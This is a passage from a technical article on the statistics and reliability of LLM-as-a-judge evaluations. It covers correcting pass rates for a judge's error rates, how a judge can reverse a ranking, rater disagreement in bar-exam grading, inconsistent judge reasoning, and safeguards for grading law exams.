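In general, let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $r$ the wrongful rejection rate among good answers and $f$ the wrongful credit rate among bad ones. The observed pass rate is

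$$p=\theta(1-r)+(1-\theta)f.$$

Subtracting $\theta$ from both sides gives the distortion:

$$p-\theta=f-\theta(r+f).$$

The bias is zero when $\theta=f/(r+f)$. With the rates above, that is about 17%, so the judge understates any true rate higher than that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $f$ at 30% and $r$ at 10%. That judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it. It also shrinks a true gap of 10 points between systems to 6.

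If the error rates are known, solving for $\theta$ recovers the true rate:

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{1-r-f}.$$

In the first example, this gives (0.686 − 0.03)/0.82 = 0.80. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which was introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

### When the correction fails

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly that the formula's denominator must not be zero. The denominator is zero if, for example, a judge rejects 60% of good answers and passes 40% of bad ones. That judge passes 40% of answers whatever their quality, so its pass rate contains no information about the system. When the denominator is close to zero, the formula magnifies small errors. If $r$ and $f$ add up to 90%, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. A negative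 denominator means the judge passes bad answers more often than good ones, and the evaluator should first check for reversed labels.

The error rates are also estimates. If people label $m_1$ good answers and $m_0$ bad ones, and the judge grades a very large number of further answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(1-r-f)^2}\left[\frac{\theta^2\,r(1-r)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right].$$

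With 160 good answers and 40 bad ones in the first example, the corrected 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Averaging the 200 human labels would give the same margin, so the correction helps here only if the judge is more accurate or the labels can be reused for other systems. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge improves on human labels alone.

The error rates must also describe the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for customer transaction agents and reports that the judge found only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. If a judge catches a fifth of all faults and raises no false alarms, a reported fault rate of 2% implies a true rate of 10%. But the paper measures the catch rate over patterns and the fault rate over conversation turns, so its corrected fault rates are only illustrations. Rubric scores have the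 same problem when errors are measured per criterion and answers are scored as a whole. If an answer must meet ten criteria and the errors are independent, a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of satisfied criteria will fail about 18% of perfect answers.

Without human labels, a reported fault rate of 0% could mean that there are no faults or that the judge misses them.

Finally, the judge's error rates must be the same in use as they were when people measured them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption. In its test, GPT-5.4 missed 9 of 70 similar pairs of items from scientific reviews and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper uses those rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that the rates may not be constant. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of good answers changes, but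 only if the judge's errors depend solely on whether an answer is correct. A literal judge breaks this condition because it treats correct inferences much more harshly than correct restatements.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator uses the literal prompt to compare two systems. System A mostly restates its sources, and only 10% of its good answers rely on an inference. System B does more of the reasoning for its readers, and 60% of its good answers rely on an inference. The judge's wrongful rejection rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5% for A and 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 32% = 20% for B. Its wrongful credit rate is 3% for both.

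| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 85% |
| Observed pass rate | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Corrected with one average $r$ of 12.5% | 87.1% | 77.5% |
| Corrected with each system's own $r$ | 80% | 85% |

The better system comes second by about eight points. Correcting both scores with the same average error rates widens the gap and can never change the order, because the formula subtracts the same amount from each score and divides by the same fraction.

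Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. The study compared answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In biology, one comparison that used shared error rates favoured the worse model with high confidence. For one judge, Gemma 4 31B, $1-r-f$ was 0.18 on Gemma 3's biology answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. In mathematics the values were 0.64 and 0.67, and the corrections worked fairly well.

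Fiedler recommends checking that $1-r-f$ is large and similar for the systems under comparison, but warns that similarity is not sufficient. Suppose a judge has $r=5\%$ and $f=20\%$ on one system, and $r=20\%$ and $f=5\%$ on another. Although $1-r-f$ is 0.75 for both, if each system had a true rate of 80%, the first would score 80% and the second 65%. Evaluators should compare both error rates directly.

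A safer method, called PPI++, starts from the average human label for each system:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(p_{\text{all}}-p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of labelled answers that people passed, $p_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers, and $p_{\text{labelled}}$ is its pass rate on the labelled ones. The method chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance, so it can give a poor judge little weight. It stayed reliable across Fiedler's simulations, but it generally needs human labels for every system.

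None of these methods corrects individual verdicts, so a developer who uses the verdicts to select answers or to reward a model during training still has to fix the prompt.

### When people disagree about the right verdict

Measuring a judge's error rate requires a correct verdict to compare against, and the result can depend heavily on who supplies that verdict. In the Thai bar-exam study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 out of 10 to the essay that applied Section 1023/1 without naming it.

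The official grading rules allow 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with "unusable" reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with "good" reasoning. They do not specify which range applies when an essay leaves out the decisive section. The pass mark is 5, so a judge that gives this essay a 6 is too generous by the first examiner's standard but correct by the standard of the other two.

Across 15 answers, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models. On the ten answers to the other two questions, agreement was 0.75 in both groups. The models therefore agreed more than the examiners only on the question that the rules left open, where agreement is not evidence that they were right.

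The study also tried 26 models as judges on the three essays that omitted the section. The strict examiner gave these essays an average of 1.3, and the other two examiners gave them 6.7 and 7.2. No model consistently matched the strict examiner. The study describes the 22 models that averaged 5 or more as converging on the majority's reading, but that category is broad, since four of them averaged less than 6, and there were only three essays. Still, the study identifies a real risk. Choosing the judge that agrees best with the average examiner would exclude a judge with the strict reading before anyone had decided whether it was correct.

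The best remedy is to state in the rubric whether a candidate must name the section or only apply it. Sometimes even a single careful reader could reasonably reach more than one verdict from the instructions. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

Forcing raters to choose one verdict hides how many of them would accept either. Suppose 40 of 100 raters think only "pass" is reasonable, 30 think only "fail" is, and 30 would accept either. If the last 30 split evenly, "pass" wins by 55 to 45. If they all choose "fail" to be safe, "fail" wins by 60 to 40, although nobody's opinion has changed. Guerdan and colleagues prove that these opinions can't be recovered from forced choices unless the options cover every combination of reasonable verdicts, for example by adding a "maybe" for cases where both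 are reasonable.

They recommend asking both raters and judges to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Whoever uses the scores can then decide how to treat the unclear cases. For instance, a content moderator might remove anything that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading.

Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that using forced-choice labels to choose a judge could lead to a choice that performed up to 31% worse than the judge their method chose. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, the best judge on a toxicity task ranked second to last under forced choice. These comparisons use the sets of reasonable verdicts as the correct standard, which favours judges chosen by that standard. They still show that the way people record their labels can determine which judge an evaluator picks.

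The evaluator should record both verdicts as acceptable for any truly open case in the test set, and report how many such cases there are, because a judge can't get them wrong.

### Steady verdicts with unsteady reasons

Repeated runs show how often a verdict flips, but a judge can reach the same verdict each time for different reasons. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four judges repeatedly checked the output of two human-resources applications against yes-or-no questions, and their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

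To compare the reasons, a program extracted the key number, quotation or assertion from each explanation and grouped the matching ones. Stability, the share of runs in the largest group, was above 90% for questions about specific items in the text, between 35% and 83% for subjective questions, and as low as 19% for word counts.

A judge might count 148 words in a text on one run and 161 on the next, and correctly pass it both times under a 200-word limit. If the text had 198 words, similar miscounts could change the verdict. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything a program can check. The figures for subjective questions are harder to interpret, because the matching program was strict enough to treat "155" and "156" as different and may also have treated two wordings of the same reason as different.

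Evaluators should read some of the explanations behind correct verdicts, because a judge can reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. It might pass the claim "A quarter of the patients withdrew" because it divided 30 withdrawals by 120 patients, or because it wrongly believes that the report contains those words. Only the first approach is likely to produce correct verdicts on other documents.

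A judge's overall verdict can also differ from what its scores on individual criteria would suggest. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), judges compared answers on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. The criterion scores left between 26% and 90% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge and settings. The usual conversion into a ranking hid almost all of this unexplained variation. Some of it may be legitimate, because the prompt told judges to weigh the criteria differently by subject, and the judge models are now old. Using a separate program to calculate the overall score, as in the five-part design, avoids the problem.

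### Safeguards from legal grading

In the October 2026 review, Nagl proposes seven safeguards for judges of law exams:

1. An examiner writes or approves a rubric for each task before grading begins. If it changes, every affected script is graded again.
2. The judge quotes evidence for each credit, and a program checks that the quotation exists.
3. The judge passes tests with known answers.
4. Repeated runs measure how much scores vary with the run, the rubric version and the model. Wrong passes and wrong fails are counted separately.
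5. People grade a sample independently, without seeing the judge's scores, and the evaluator accepts several grades where several are defensible.
6. The judge proposes a grade, but the examiner reads every script and decides.
7. A log, similar in purpose to a Judge Card, records the versions, prompts, quotations and human corrections.

Most of these practices would suit other kinds of grading. A failed quotation check counts as a fault in the grading system and never lowers the candidate's score. The evaluator must also repeat the human comparison when the model changes, since one study found that updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

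Nagl also warns against adjusting a judge's scores to match human ones without an examiner's approval. Changing the weights or how scores convert to grades changes the standard, even if agreement improves.

A Polish study in the review shows why the known answers should include some with serious errors. An LLM judge given the official criteria and solution scored three model-written legal judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given the same three judgments 8 to 37 points and failed them all for fundamental errors.

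Nagl found no test of whether LLM judges of legal work handle follow-on errors fairly. In the trial example, an answer might misread 30 withdrawals as 40, then subtract correctly from the total and report that 80 patients completed. German exam law bars examiners from penalising the same error twice, so a student would lose marks for the misreading but not for the subtraction. But readers of a summary would get two wrong numbers, and an evaluator might reasonably penalise both. The expected score for such an item therefore has to be based on the rubric's purpose.

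Each safeguard has some support from law or other fields, but nobody has tested all seven together. Passing known tests shows only that a judge resists known tricks, so a judge that supplies rewards still needs monitoring during training. Human review can also take a lot of work. In one calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items for the results to be as accurate as human grading.
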